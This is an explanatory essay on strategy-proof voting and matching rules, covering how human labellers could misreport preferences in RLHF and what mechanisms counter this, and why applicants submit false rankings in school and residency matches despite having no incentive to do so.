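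This *median rule* is strategy-proof if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*. That means the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has one favourite and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are. A person may dislike cold more than heat, as long as more of either is always worse. Hervé Moulin published the classic analysis in 1980. When preferences are single-peaked, it is also true that no group can all gain by lying together.

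The condition can fail even for a thermostat. Suppose the flatmates open the windows at 23 degrees, and Cleo likes fresh air so much that she prefers 23 to 22, though she still likes 18 best. She now gains by entering 30, because that raises the middle entry from 22 to 23.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If each flatmate's discomfort is the square of the distance from her favourite temperature, the average of the true wishes, 21, gives a total discomfort of 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, while the median gives 16 + 0 + 1 = 17.

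When at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, no rule can replace the median. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that in this case every strategy-proof voting rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof, because voting for the option a voter likes less can only help it win.

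### RLHF as an election

A chatbot's answers don't usually lie along a line, and developers who pool comparisons from many annotators are in effect holding an election. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that standard RLHF implicitly uses a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An and Du's 2026 review of learned rules for collective decisions, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cites this as a case in which designers adopted a voting rule unintentionally.

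Under the Borda count, an option gets one point from each voter for every other option that the voter ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins. Similarly, in RLHF, an answer gets a win each time an annotator prefers it to another. When developers fit one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled comparisons, they adjust the rewards until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the answer with the most wins therefore gets the highest reward.

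Suppose five annotators compare three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. Nobody likes C. If the two who prefer B pretend that A is the worst, the wins change:

| | All five are honest | Two annotators rank C above A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

With honest labels, the fitted model scores A about 0.4 points above B. After the lie, it scores B about 0.3 points above A, although three of the five annotators still prefer A. The two who lied reported their favourite truthfully and misreported only a comparison that looked unimportant because C had no chance of winning.

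### One labeller against nine

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harm such lies can do when a system is designed to serve people who disagree. In its model, $k$ labellers each compare $n$ pairs of outputs. Each labeller's reward function is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and she wants the final policy to score well under her own weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across all labellers.

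One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates every labeller's weights and then picks the policy with the highest total, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that it is not strategy-proof. If we call the example's two features accuracy and friendliness, one answer scores ½ on each, and another scores ¾ for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. The first labeller cares only about accuracy and the second only about friendliness, so the first answer wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first labeller pretends that she dislikes friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, the first answer's total falls to ½ and the second answer wins with its total still at ¾. Her own reward rises from ½ to ¾.

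MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the worst-off labeller as well off as possible, fails in the same way. If the second labeller now gives both features a weight of ½ and both labellers report honestly, the method picks the first answer, which is worth ½ to each. If the first labeller instead tells the same lie, that answer appears to leave her with nothing, so the method picks the second.

One liar can also ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose nine labellers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and a tenth cares only about seeing a certain slogan. Nobody cares about length. One answer scores 10 for accuracy. Another, which is very long and hints at the slogan, scores 0 for accuracy, 10.1 for length and 0.1 for the slogan. Honest reports give the accurate answer a total of 90 and the long one 0.1. If the method accepts weights of up to 9, the tenth labeller can claim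 to care about length with a weight of 9. The long answer then seems to be worth 90.9 and wins, which gives the tenth labeller 0.1 and the other nine nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one strategic labeller can make the policy almost as bad as possible. This worst case requires the honest labellers' preferences to be mild compared with the strongest that anyone may report. If each of the nine honest labellers had an accuracy weight of 9, their total would be 810, and one liar could not outweigh them.

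### What counts as a lie about a random choice

Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest labels are partly random, so it isn't obvious what counts as misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues define it as drawing labels from the probabilities given by a reward function other than the labeller's own. A method is strategy-proof if misreporting never raises the labeller's expected reward.

They argue against defining misreporting as changing individual labels, because this would blur the line between manipulation and correcting noise. For example, a labeller who values one text 2 points above another should prefer it in about 88 per cent of comparisons. Suppose that by chance she preferred it in only seven out of ten. If she changes two of the other three labels, she may well gain, but she also makes the record a more accurate description of what she wants.

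The definition doesn't cover a labeller who lies about a few selected comparisons in a pattern that no single set of weights would produce.

### The price of ruling out every lie

Under this definition, one simple strategy-proof method is to always follow the same labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof method can guarantee a much better result than this. In the worst case, the method's policy achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, however much data it has.

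The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a possible output with its own feature. A labeller's reward is 1 for her favourite, slightly less than 1 for her second choice and almost nothing for the rest. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule, so it must either follow one labeller or always choose between the same two outputs.

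Suppose there are ten labellers and the method always picks the first labeller's favourite output. The other nine may like that output least and her second choice most. The method can then pick an output worth 1 in total over one worth almost 10. A method that always chooses between the same two outputs can do even worse, because both may be worth almost nothing to everybody.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help either. If the ten labellers have ten different favourites but share a second choice, the lottery always picks an output worth about 1 in total, even though the shared second choice is worth almost 10.

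With 100 labellers, a developer who knows nothing about their preferences can therefore guarantee at most 1 per cent. If the labellers broadly agree, following any one of them would do far better.

### The pessimistic median

To get a stronger guarantee, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept that labellers may gain a little by lying. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies the median rule to estimated weights. An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate. The method has five steps:

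1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are reasonably compatible with her answers.
3. Pick one candidate from each labeller's set and take the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every combination of candidates gives a set of possible medians.
4. Value each policy by the possible median that is least favourable to it. This is the pessimistic part, which guards against policies that look good only because of an estimation error.
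5. Choose the policy with the highest value.

Suppose three labellers give humour weights of 5, 1 and −2. The median is 1, so the method favours humour. The third labeller could claim a weight of −100, but the median would still be 1.

This protection depends on a strong assumption by Kleine Buening and colleagues that a policy can set its average level of each feature independently, anywhere between fixed limits. The best policy then sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if the median weight is negative. The labellers are in effect voting on each feature separately, with only two possible results, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer rules out a strategy-proof method. If the developer could observe everyone's weights directly, the method would be exactly strategy-proof.

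Estimation errors bring back a small incentive to lie. A labeller with a humour weight of only 0.01 might exaggerate so that an error doesn't make her seem to dislike it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeller $i$ can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the policies that could result. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require the data to cover only the best policy. Here they have to cover every policy, because a lie could lead the method to any of them. The labeller cannot manipulate $\kappa_i$, which depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers.

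If the labellers are honest, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the worst labeller's data cover the best policy. The same limit holds if they use any strategy that serves them at least as well as every alternative, whatever the others do. More labellers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. After doubling their number, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term where it was. The extra factor of $k$ remains even if all the labellers want the same thing.

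The first term comes from replacing the average of the labellers' weights with their median, and its proof treats the two as nearly equal in a large group. They are if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in general. If 60 per cent of labellers give humour a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6, however many labellers there are. The method would then choose as much humour as possible, although labellers would on average be better off with as little as possible. The guarantee seems to require a symmetry that the theorem doesn't mention.

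The assumption about independent features is also hard to satisfy in text, since an answer can't be both as short as possible and as detailed as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, so we don't yet know how the method would work with real annotators.

### Charging people for their influence

Payments can remove the incentive to lie without restricting which preferences people may have. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each person for the harm her report does to others.

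Suppose Cleo and her two flatmates have to choose between 18 and 22 degrees. Having 18 instead of 22 is worth 6 euros to Cleo, while having 22 instead of 18 is worth 2 euros to one flatmate and 3 to the other. The flat is heated to 18 because 6 is more than the flatmates' total of 5, and Cleo pays 5 euros, which is what the choice of 18 takes from them in value. If 18 degrees were worth only 4 euros to her, she could still get it by claiming 6, but she would pay 5 euros for something worth 4. Exaggerating cannot lower the charge, because it depends only on the others' reports.

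The rule assumes that people weigh the outcome against money, and that a euro is worth about the same to each of them. Otherwise a rich labeller's mild preference could outweigh a poor one's strong need. The rule also doesn't protect against groups who misreport together. If both of Cleo's opponents claimed that 22 degrees was worth 100 euros to them, they would win and neither would pay anything, because either claim would be enough on its own.

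Several research groups have adapted VCG-type payments to the training of language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical in real applications. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, add that paying for every query would be expensive, and that most of these schemes handle only one round of reports. Labellers who report repeatedly have more opportunities to manipulate the system.

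When no exact rule is known, developers can train a neural network to set the outcomes and payments, and penalise it for any gain that someone could get by lying. An and Du point out that the training program has to search for the most profitable lie, and if it misses one, the network appears resistant to manipulation in training but remains open to it.

### Rewarding answers without knowing the truth

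A platform may want to pay for honest answers that it has no way to check. If it paid annotators for agreeing with each other, anyone with an unusual opinion would earn more by reporting the common one.

*Peer prediction* avoids this by paying a person according to how well her answer helps to predict someone else's. Suppose people who prefer text B expect a random peer to choose B with probability 0.3, while those who prefer text A expect this with probability 0.1. The platform knows these figures. When an annotator answers, it forecasts a peer's choice with the matching figure and pays her 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. Someone who prefers B can expect

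$$1 - 0.3\times 0.7^2 - 0.7\times 0.3^2 = 0.79$$

if she says so, and

$$1 - 0.3\times 0.9^2 - 0.7\times 0.1^2 = 0.75$$

if she claims to prefer A. Honesty therefore pays although her opinion is unpopular.

Answering honestly is worthwhile only if the peer is honest too. If everyone agreed to always answer A, the forecast would be off by 0.1 each time and everyone would earn 0.99, more than honest people would. The platform must also know how opinions are related across the population.

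Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, doesn't require the platform to know this. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. In the example, someone who prefers B expects 30 per cent of people to choose it. She also expects most of the others to predict only 10 per cent, so she expects B to be more common than predicted. The argument requires a large group whose members interpret their own opinions in the same way, and each person has to answer an additional question.

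Both schemes assume that people care about the payment and not about what the platform does with their answers. The labeller who wants to promote a slogan would give up a few cents to do so.

### Earning influence through accuracy

A platform can later check labellers' answers to some questions. Hao and Duan consider a navigation service that asks drivers whether a road is congested and uses their reports to fine-tune a language model. Road sensors show after a delay whether the road was congested. Each driver reports a probability, and the service combines the reports using weights that depend on each driver's past accuracy.

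The weights can encourage lying. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, the truth is 1 if there is congestion and 0 if there is none. A report earns a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who thinks congestion is 60 per cent likely can expect a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if she reports 0.6, but 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she reports 0.8.

Hao and Duan instead multiply each driver's weight after every round by

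$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{her average squared error in that round}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The same driver's expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.28 if she reports 0.8. More generally, a person minimises her expected squared error by reporting exactly what she believes, so honesty gives her the highest expected weight.

Small changes to the formula can remove this property. Hedge, a common method, multiplies the weight by an exponential function of the squared error. With a learning rate of 1, a driver who believes 0.6 would do best to report about 0.68. Another common method estimates the truth from the reports, which rewards people for siding with the majority. The median rule has a different weakness, which is that it never gives more influence to the drivers who are usually right.

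Hao and Duan prove that over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, the total squared error of their method exceeds that of the single most accurate worker by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. For five workers, the excess is at most 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate had over 90 per cent of the weight after 500 rounds. If the platform can ask only one worker per round, a modified version still works but learns more slowly. In that simulation, the best worker's share approached 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds. Occasional errors in the checks do limited harm, because if the checks are wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, no worker gains by shifting her report more than $\varepsilon$ from her true belief.

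This method needs no payments, but a developer can't use it to learn which of two poems people prefer, because nobody will later discover the right answer. It also assumes that workers want weight for its own sake, or for pay that depends on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise an earlier version by Hao and Duan on similar grounds, arguing that people care about what the final policy does. A driver who wants less traffic on her street might report accurately for months, then use the influence she has gained to report a fake traffic jam there.

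Accuracy weights differ from filters for careless answers. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) show chatbot users pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will choose it about half the time. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from these choices and discard the labels of those who seem careless. A strategic user could pass this test by choosing honestly whenever the choice doesn't affect her cause, and an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style might have her labels discarded.

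Developers who don't know why labels might be false can try to limit the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention methods that assume an adversary has corrupted a fixed share of the data and look for a policy that performs well anyway. These methods make no assumption about motives, but they give labellers no more reason to be honest, and the developer has to guess how much of the data is false.

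### Do real labellers misreport?

The theory shows that labellers could gain by lying, but not whether they lie in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might slant their answers to spread views they favour, but document no case of it.

Hao and Duan cite two examples of actual misreporting. Weather forecasters have exaggerated the chance of rain, which they attribute to a wish for more influence on a platform's combined forecast. A simpler explanation is that people complain more about unexpected rain than about an unexpectedly dry day. In the clearer example, a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claimed to have the background or equipment that a well-paid task required. This shows that people who label data will lie for money, but these workers lied about themselves to get the work, not about which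 output they preferred.

The direct evidence in these papers is therefore limited. An annotator whose pay doesn't depend on her answers may have little reason to slant them, and the experiments that Bailey and Tovey cite suggest that people rarely lie when they gain nothing by it. The incentive is stronger for someone with a stake in what the system will say, such as a company whose products a chatbot might recommend. If the chatbot learns from its users' ratings, that company can also open many accounts, each of which would count as a separate labeller.

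## Telling the two apart and choosing a remedy under doubt

Researchers know little about whether annotators misreport, but much more about whether people do so when ranking schools and jobs. The organisers of many of these markets have removed the incentive to lie, so anyone who still submits a false ranking must have some other reason. This makes these markets a good place to test whether an observer can tell misrepresentation from miscommunication.

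### A rule that makes honesty safe

Many of these markets use *deferred acceptance*, which is the Gale–Shapley algorithm with the applicants making the offers. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A full programme rejects the lowest-ranked applicant it has kept if one it ranks higher applies. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

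Under this rule, an applicant gains nothing by lying about her ranking. Suppose she would love to work at a popular hospital that will probably turn her down. She can apply there first without hurting her chances elsewhere, because her second choice will still consider her on equal terms with everyone it has kept so far. Dana, who had to lie to get the job she wanted when the firms made the offers, could now simply apply to South. Under the Boston mechanism, by contrast, programmes fill their places for good in each round, so an applicant whose first choice rejects her may find her second choice full.

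### How many people rank untruthfully

In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 American medical students who had just used a version of deferred acceptance to apply for their first hospital posts. Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for places at five imaginary programmes. A place at the best one earned a 50-dollar gift card and a place at the worst 7.50 dollars. Everyone had some chance at every programme, so leaving one out or ranking a lower-paying programme above a higher-paying one could only reduce a student's expected earnings. Even so, 23 per cent did one of these. About two thirds of them listed all five programmes but in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out.

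*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports an experiment in which 324 parents and 216 students competed in groups of 18 for places at seven schools. A place at a participant's favourite school paid £55, and a place at their least favourite paid £2. Under deferred acceptance, only 26 per cent of the parents and 22 per cent of the students ranked the schools truthfully, although 88 per cent of participants had passed quizzes on the rules. This measure is strict, since a parent who swapped her two least favourite schools counted as untruthful. In earlier laboratory experiments, the truthful share ranged from 16 per cent to over 90 per cent.

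Someone may rank an attainable school first to improve her chances, even when the assignment rule already rewards honest rankings. She misrepresents her preferences deliberately, but only because she misunderstands the rule. The remedy is to correct her misunderstanding rather than to change her incentives.

Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain such lists. The medical students who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to rank truthfully, but in Freer and colleagues' experiment the better reasoners were less likely to. Distrust of the organisers doesn't explain them either, at least among the medical students, 97 per cent of whom trusted the real matching programme to run its algorithm honestly.

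Language models seem to have less trouble with these rules than people do. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language-model agents submit rankings for imaginary applicants. The agents were truthful much more often than people in comparable experiments, about half of whom had ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance. But the agents' honesty didn't simply follow the incentives, since they were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, than under a variant of deferred acceptance that can reward lying. An agent may therefore rank truthfully because it tends to follow instructions, without having worked out that lying can't help. A person who let such an agent apply for her would still have to tell it what she wanted.

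### When a false ranking makes sense

Some of these rankings may not be mistakes at all. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, consider applicants who compare the place they get with the places they had hoped for, and who feel a disappointment more strongly than an equally large pleasant surprise. Suppose the local school is worth $x$ to such an applicant and she is sure of a place there. An elite school is worth $\Delta$ more, and she has a chance $p$ of getting in. If she ranks the elite school first, her expected satisfaction is

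$$x + p\,\Delta - \Lambda\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Lambda$ measures the extra weight of disappointments. If she ranks the local school first, she gets $x$ for certain.

Suppose the local school is worth 5 to her, the elite school is worth 10, and $\Lambda$ is 2. With a 60 per cent chance of admission, ranking the elite school first is worth 5 + 3 − 2.4 = 5.6, so she ranks truthfully. With a 10 per cent chance it is worth only 5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 4.6, so she does better to rank the local school first, which means that deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for people like her.

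Whether her list misrepresents her depends on what the observer uses it for. She would rather attend the elite school, so he would be wrong to infer from it that she thinks the local one is better. But if he wants to leave her as satisfied as possible, taking any disappointment into account, he should follow her list.

Meisner and von Wangenheim's theory predicts that if an applicant's true order is A, B, C, D, E and she ranks C first, she will rank B above A and D above E. A list that begins C, A, B would contradict the theory. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that the most common false rankings in an experiment by Shengwu Li (2017) fit the predicted pattern. But confused applicants could produce some of the same lists, so a list that fits doesn't show that the applicant feared disappointment.

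### Asking people why

The obvious way to find out why someone submitted a false ranking is to ask her. In 2012 Alex Rees-Jones surveyed 579 medical students after they had submitted their lists for the real match (*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, 2016). Of these students, 17 per cent said their list did not exactly match their true order of preference. Only 5 per cent of the students said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. The remaining 11 per cent gave other reasons, often family or location.

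Many in this last group may have reported their preferences accurately. A student might admire a hospital in Boston but rank one in Chicago first because her husband works there. Her list shows what she wants, all things considered. But if she takes "true preferences" in the survey to mean her professional ones, she will wrongly answer that her list was untruthful.

The answers are also a poor guide to how common mistakes are, because someone who hasn't noticed her mistake will say that her list is truthful. And when a student told Rees-Jones that she had strategised, her answer didn't show whether she knew that strategising couldn't work.

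### Changing the incentive

An observer can learn more by changing what a false report would achieve while keeping the question the same. In the shared flat, he could keep the same dials but make the thermostat use the middle entry instead of the average. If Cleo has been entering 9 to pull the average down, she will now enter 18. She will keep entering 9 if she has been misreading the dial, but also if she doesn't realise that a low entry no longer helps.

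Rees-Jones and Skowronek ran a controlled version of this test by randomly assigning each medical student a test score, which affected how the imaginary programmes ranked her. Everyone received the same instructions. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6 per cent of students ranked untruthfully, compared with 14.0 per cent in the second-highest tenth. If careless slips were equally common at every score, they could explain at most 14.0 of the 28.6 percentage points, so about half of the false rankings in the lower group must have had another cause.

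The test doesn't identify that cause. Students with low scores may have tried in vain to make up for a weak position by strategising, or they may have wanted to avoid disappointment. They also had less reason to be careful, because how they ordered programmes that would probably reject them made little difference to their earnings. The comparison shows only how common false rankings were in each group, so we can't infer from it why any particular student submitted one.

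Freer and colleagues varied the rule, having some parents use deferred acceptance and others use one of two rules that can reward lying. The shares who reported truthfully were 26, 29 and 23 per cent, and did not differ significantly. If the parents had understood and followed their incentives, we would expect more truthful reports under deferred acceptance. But this test is less clean, because profitable lies under the other two rules are hard to find and each group had to read different instructions.

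### Offering an option that nobody should refuse

An observer usually can't check a ranking against a person's true preferences because he doesn't know them, but he can when one option is plainly better than another. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found such a pair of options in the Israeli system for admission to graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offered places both with and without a prestigious, unconditional scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. Of 704 lists that included the unfunded version, 137 (19.5 per cent) ranked it above the funded version or left the funded version out.

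Every message that applicants received from the matching system included a statement that a false ranking could only hurt them, and an on-screen warning appeared if they ranked only one version of a place. Very few complained of technical problems. When Hassidim and colleagues later telephoned applicants, they reached 53 who had submitted a false ranking, and only 29 of them said that they had. The usual explanations were that their chances of a scholarship were slim and that they had hoped to improve their chances of admission. These explanations suggest futile strategising, but people may also invent a reason afterwards for something they did without thinking.

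The test can't exclude the fear of disappointment, because an applicant who gives up on a scholarship in advance can't be disappointed when she doesn't get it. Freer and colleagues use a sharper test in their experiment, counting it as an obvious mistake if a participant is certain of a place at her favourite school but doesn't put it first. Since $p = 1$ in the formula above, she has no disappointment to fear and no need to improve her chances, so the most likely explanation is a slip or a thorough misunderstanding. Parents rarely made this mistake, and students made it significantly more often. The two groups were untruthful about equally often, but apparently for different reasons, and Freer and colleagues conclude that the parents' false rankings were more deliberate.

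A developer could add a similar test to a set of comparisons by pairing a good answer with a copy that contains several obvious errors. Like Cai and Li's filter, this would catch careless annotators but not strategic ones.

### Mistakes that change nothing

In the Australian state of Victoria, many university courses came in two versions that differed only in price. The median price was about 17,000 Australian dollars a year for the full-fee version and about 7,000 for the subsidised one. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, examined 27,922 applicants who had left space on their course lists, and found that 1,009 of them listed the full-fee version of a course without the subsidised one. That was 3.6 per cent of the applicants examined, but about 35 per cent of those who listed a full-fee version.

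They then asked what would have happened if each of these applicants had added the cheap version to her list. Putting it just above the expensive one would have changed the result for 14 people, and putting it at the top would have changed it for 201. At least 80 per cent of the mistakes therefore made no difference, usually because the applicant's exam score was too low for the cheap version. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite similar estimates for other countries, where 2 to 8 per cent of the clear mistakes affected the result in Israel and 12 to 19 per cent did in Hungary. The mistakes that affected the result in Hungary lost applicants more than 3,000 dollars each on average.

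After Victorian applicants learned their scores and could revise their lists, more of them left out a cheap version of a course, but fewer made a mistake that mattered. This fits people who don't bother to list courses they can't get. Artemov, Che and He's 2018 slides, also called *Strategic “Mistakes”*, describe a test for futile strategising too. Someone who wrongly thought realistic first choices improved her chances would cut ambitious courses from the top of her list but keep safe ones at the bottom, so her list would cover a narrower range of entry scores. The lists with mistakes did not cover a narrower range than the others.

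An applicant can thus submit a false ranking because he doesn't care where he places a course he can't get into. He isn't trying to mislead anyone and may not care whether the ranking is corrected. Most such mistakes don't matter to an observer who only has to assign places. But an observer who ignored them when inferring which courses people would like to take would wrongly conclude that weak applicants dislike the most popular ones.

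### Changing the words

The opposite test is to keep the incentive the same and change the question or the explanation. For example, larger numerals on Cleo's dial will change her entry if she has been misreading it, but not if she has been trying to pull down the average.

Answers about honesty are particularly sensitive to wording. In another survey of the Israeli applicants, 1 per cent said they had not submitted their true preferences and 18 per cent said their lists were only partially truthful. When asked a different question, 13 per cent said they had deliberately moved up a programme that ranked them high, even though they might have preferred others. Hassidim and colleagues take these differences as a sign that such surveys are unreliable.

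In their experiment, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked half of the medical students where they expected to end up, and reminded them of their answer when they filled in their lists. The reminder didn't affect the pay, and the share of truthful rankings was the same with or without it. This is only weak evidence against Meisner and von Wangenheim's theory. If the fear of disappointment were important, we might expect the reminder to make some difference, but it drew attention to the students' expectations without changing them.

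Advice seems to have more effect. Medical students who had taken advice from the matching programme's website were about 10 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully than otherwise similar students. Careful students may be more likely to read the website, so the advice may not be the cause. Rees-Jones describes a field experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov that avoids this problem. In it, plain advice to tell the truth worked substantially better than a detailed explanation of a strategy-proof rule.

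How a person responds to new wording therefore can't show what she had in mind before. Someone who becomes truthful after advice may have understood her mistake or just done as she was told. Someone with a real reason to lie might also become honest if the new wording made her feel guilty. If her behaviour doesn't change, the new explanation may have been as confusing as the old one.

### A side bet

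Knowing what chance of admission an applicant thinks she has would help an observer tell a fear of disappointment from a misunderstanding, but she may misreport that belief too. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Elias Tsakas, 2021) gives a way to check a stated belief with one additional choice.

Suppose a woman thinks her candidate has a 50 per cent chance of winning an election. A researcher offers her a prize, which she is more likely to win the more accurate her forecast is. If she would enjoy the prize twice as much with her candidate elected, she will care more about being right in that case, and her best report under the standard scoring rule is 67 per cent.

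The researcher now offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means that she gets the prize and he makes a donation to her candidate's campaign, and tails means that neither happens. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. Suppose the donation would raise her candidate's chances to 60 per cent, and the prize is worth 2 to her if he wins and 1 if he loses. The prize is then worth

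$$\tfrac12(0.6\times 2+0.4\times 1)=0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(0.5\times 2+0.5\times 1)=0.75$$

in the two tosses. The donation is equally likely in both, so she chooses the first. Tsakas proves that this choice always reveals an exaggerated forecast, while a preference for the second toss reveals an understated one. If she doesn't mind which toss she gets, her forecast was accurate.

An observer could adapt the method to school choice by replacing the donation with an additional place at the elite school. He would learn whether an applicant had overstated or understated her chances, but not by how much. The method also requires something that everyone agrees would raise the probability being forecast. It detects people who misreport because they care about the outcome, and its guarantee assumes that they understand both the forecast and the bet. If an applicant misread the scale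 when she gave her forecast, her choice between the coin tosses wouldn't reveal it. The method also doesn't reveal which school she prefers.

### The wrong remedy on the thermostat

An observer often has to choose a remedy before knowing the cause. In the flat, the true wishes are 18, 22 and 23 degrees, and choosing the middle entry gives no one a reason to lie. But if the second flatmate, who wants 22, misreads her dial and enters 13, the middle entry becomes 18 and the temperature falls by 4 degrees. Under the average it would fall by only 3, from 21 to 18. A rule that removes the incentive to lie still counts every slip as a sincere wish. Someone should ask her whether she meant 13, since she would correct it at once.

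Under the averaging rule, asking Cleo to confirm her entry doesn't reveal what she wants. She entered 9 to get 18 degrees, so she confirms the 9. Her confirmation can even make the record more misleading. Suppose an observer thought there was a 20 per cent chance that she wanted 9 degrees, a 40 per cent chance that she was strategising and a 40 per cent chance that she had slipped. If anyone who had slipped would correct the entry, her confirmation raises the chance that she wants 9 to one third and the chance that she is strategising to two thirds. An observer who had considered slips but not strategy would now be certain that she wants 9.

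We can compare the remedies by adding up the squares of the flatmates' distances from their favourite temperatures, as before. Suppose that either the second flatmate misreads her dial or Cleo lies whenever it pays, but not both, and that people correct their slips when asked:

| | The second flatmate misreads her dial | Cleo lies if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with confirmation | 14 | 41 |
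| Middle entry, without confirmation | 41 | 17 |
| Middle entry, with confirmation | 17 | 17 |

Each remedy on its own fails badly if the observer has guessed the wrong cause. Using both causes a little extra discomfort when the problem is a slip, because the middle entry suits the flatmates slightly less well than the average of their true wishes. If the observer thinks a slip has probability $q$, averaging with confirmation has an expected discomfort of $41 - 27q$. This is lower than the 17 from using both only if $q$ is above 8/9, so he should use both unless he is about 89 per cent sure that the problem is a slip.

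The two remedies also support each other. When the thermostat uses the middle entry, Cleo gains nothing by answering falsely if it asks whether she meant 9, so her answer is better evidence of what she wants. It is not conclusive, because she may misunderstand the rule or hide her wish from her flatmates to avoid an argument.

### Rules that people can see through

People who strategise when it cannot help them already face a rule under which honesty is their best choice, so they need a rule that makes this easier to see. Li proposed a standard for this in 2017. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if the worst outcome a person can get by being honest is at least as good as the best she can get by departing from honesty.

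The middle-entry thermostat doesn't meet this standard. If Cleo enters 18 and both her flatmates enter 30, she gets 30 degrees. If she enters 9 and her flatmates enter 18 and 23, she gets exactly 18. To see that lying can't help, she has to compare her two entries while holding the others' entries fixed, case by case, and many people don't reason this way.

Li's experiment compared two versions of a rule under which people choose prizes in a fixed order. In one version, they submitted rankings in advance and a computer chose for them. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that nearly 30 per cent of those rankings were false. In the other version, people chose from the remaining prizes when their turn came, so anyone who picked her favourite of those prizes was certain to get it. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that most of the mistakes disappeared in this version.

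Li's explanation is that the second version is easier to understand. Meisner and von Wangenheim point out that it would also help people who fear disappointment, since they can see what is available and no longer have to hope for something they may not get, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. But an organiser who can't tell confused applicants from those who fear disappointment can use such a rule to help both.

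But few rules are this simple. Rees-Jones cites a proof by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski that no rule which always produces stable matchings is obviously strategy-proof, so hospitals and schools would have to give up stability to use an obviously strategy-proof rule. The flatmates could take turns to set the heating for a month. None of them would have a reason to lie, but their total discomfort would average (41 + 17 + 26)/3 = 28, compared with 17 if they used the middle entry and everyone answered honestly.

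### Estimates that tolerate false reports

An observer who only wants to learn preferences from reports doesn't always need to find out why some of them are false. Suppose an applicant has an exam score of 70. Medicine requires 95, nursing 65 and biology 60. She lists nursing and then biology, and gets a place in nursing. Artemov and colleagues assume only that she got the course she most prefers among those her score qualifies her for. This implies that she prefers nursing to biology, but not that she prefers nursing to medicine. An observer who took her list at face value would conclude that she prefers nursing to both, though she may have left medicine out because she was confused, feared disappointment or saw no point in applying without a chance of getting in.

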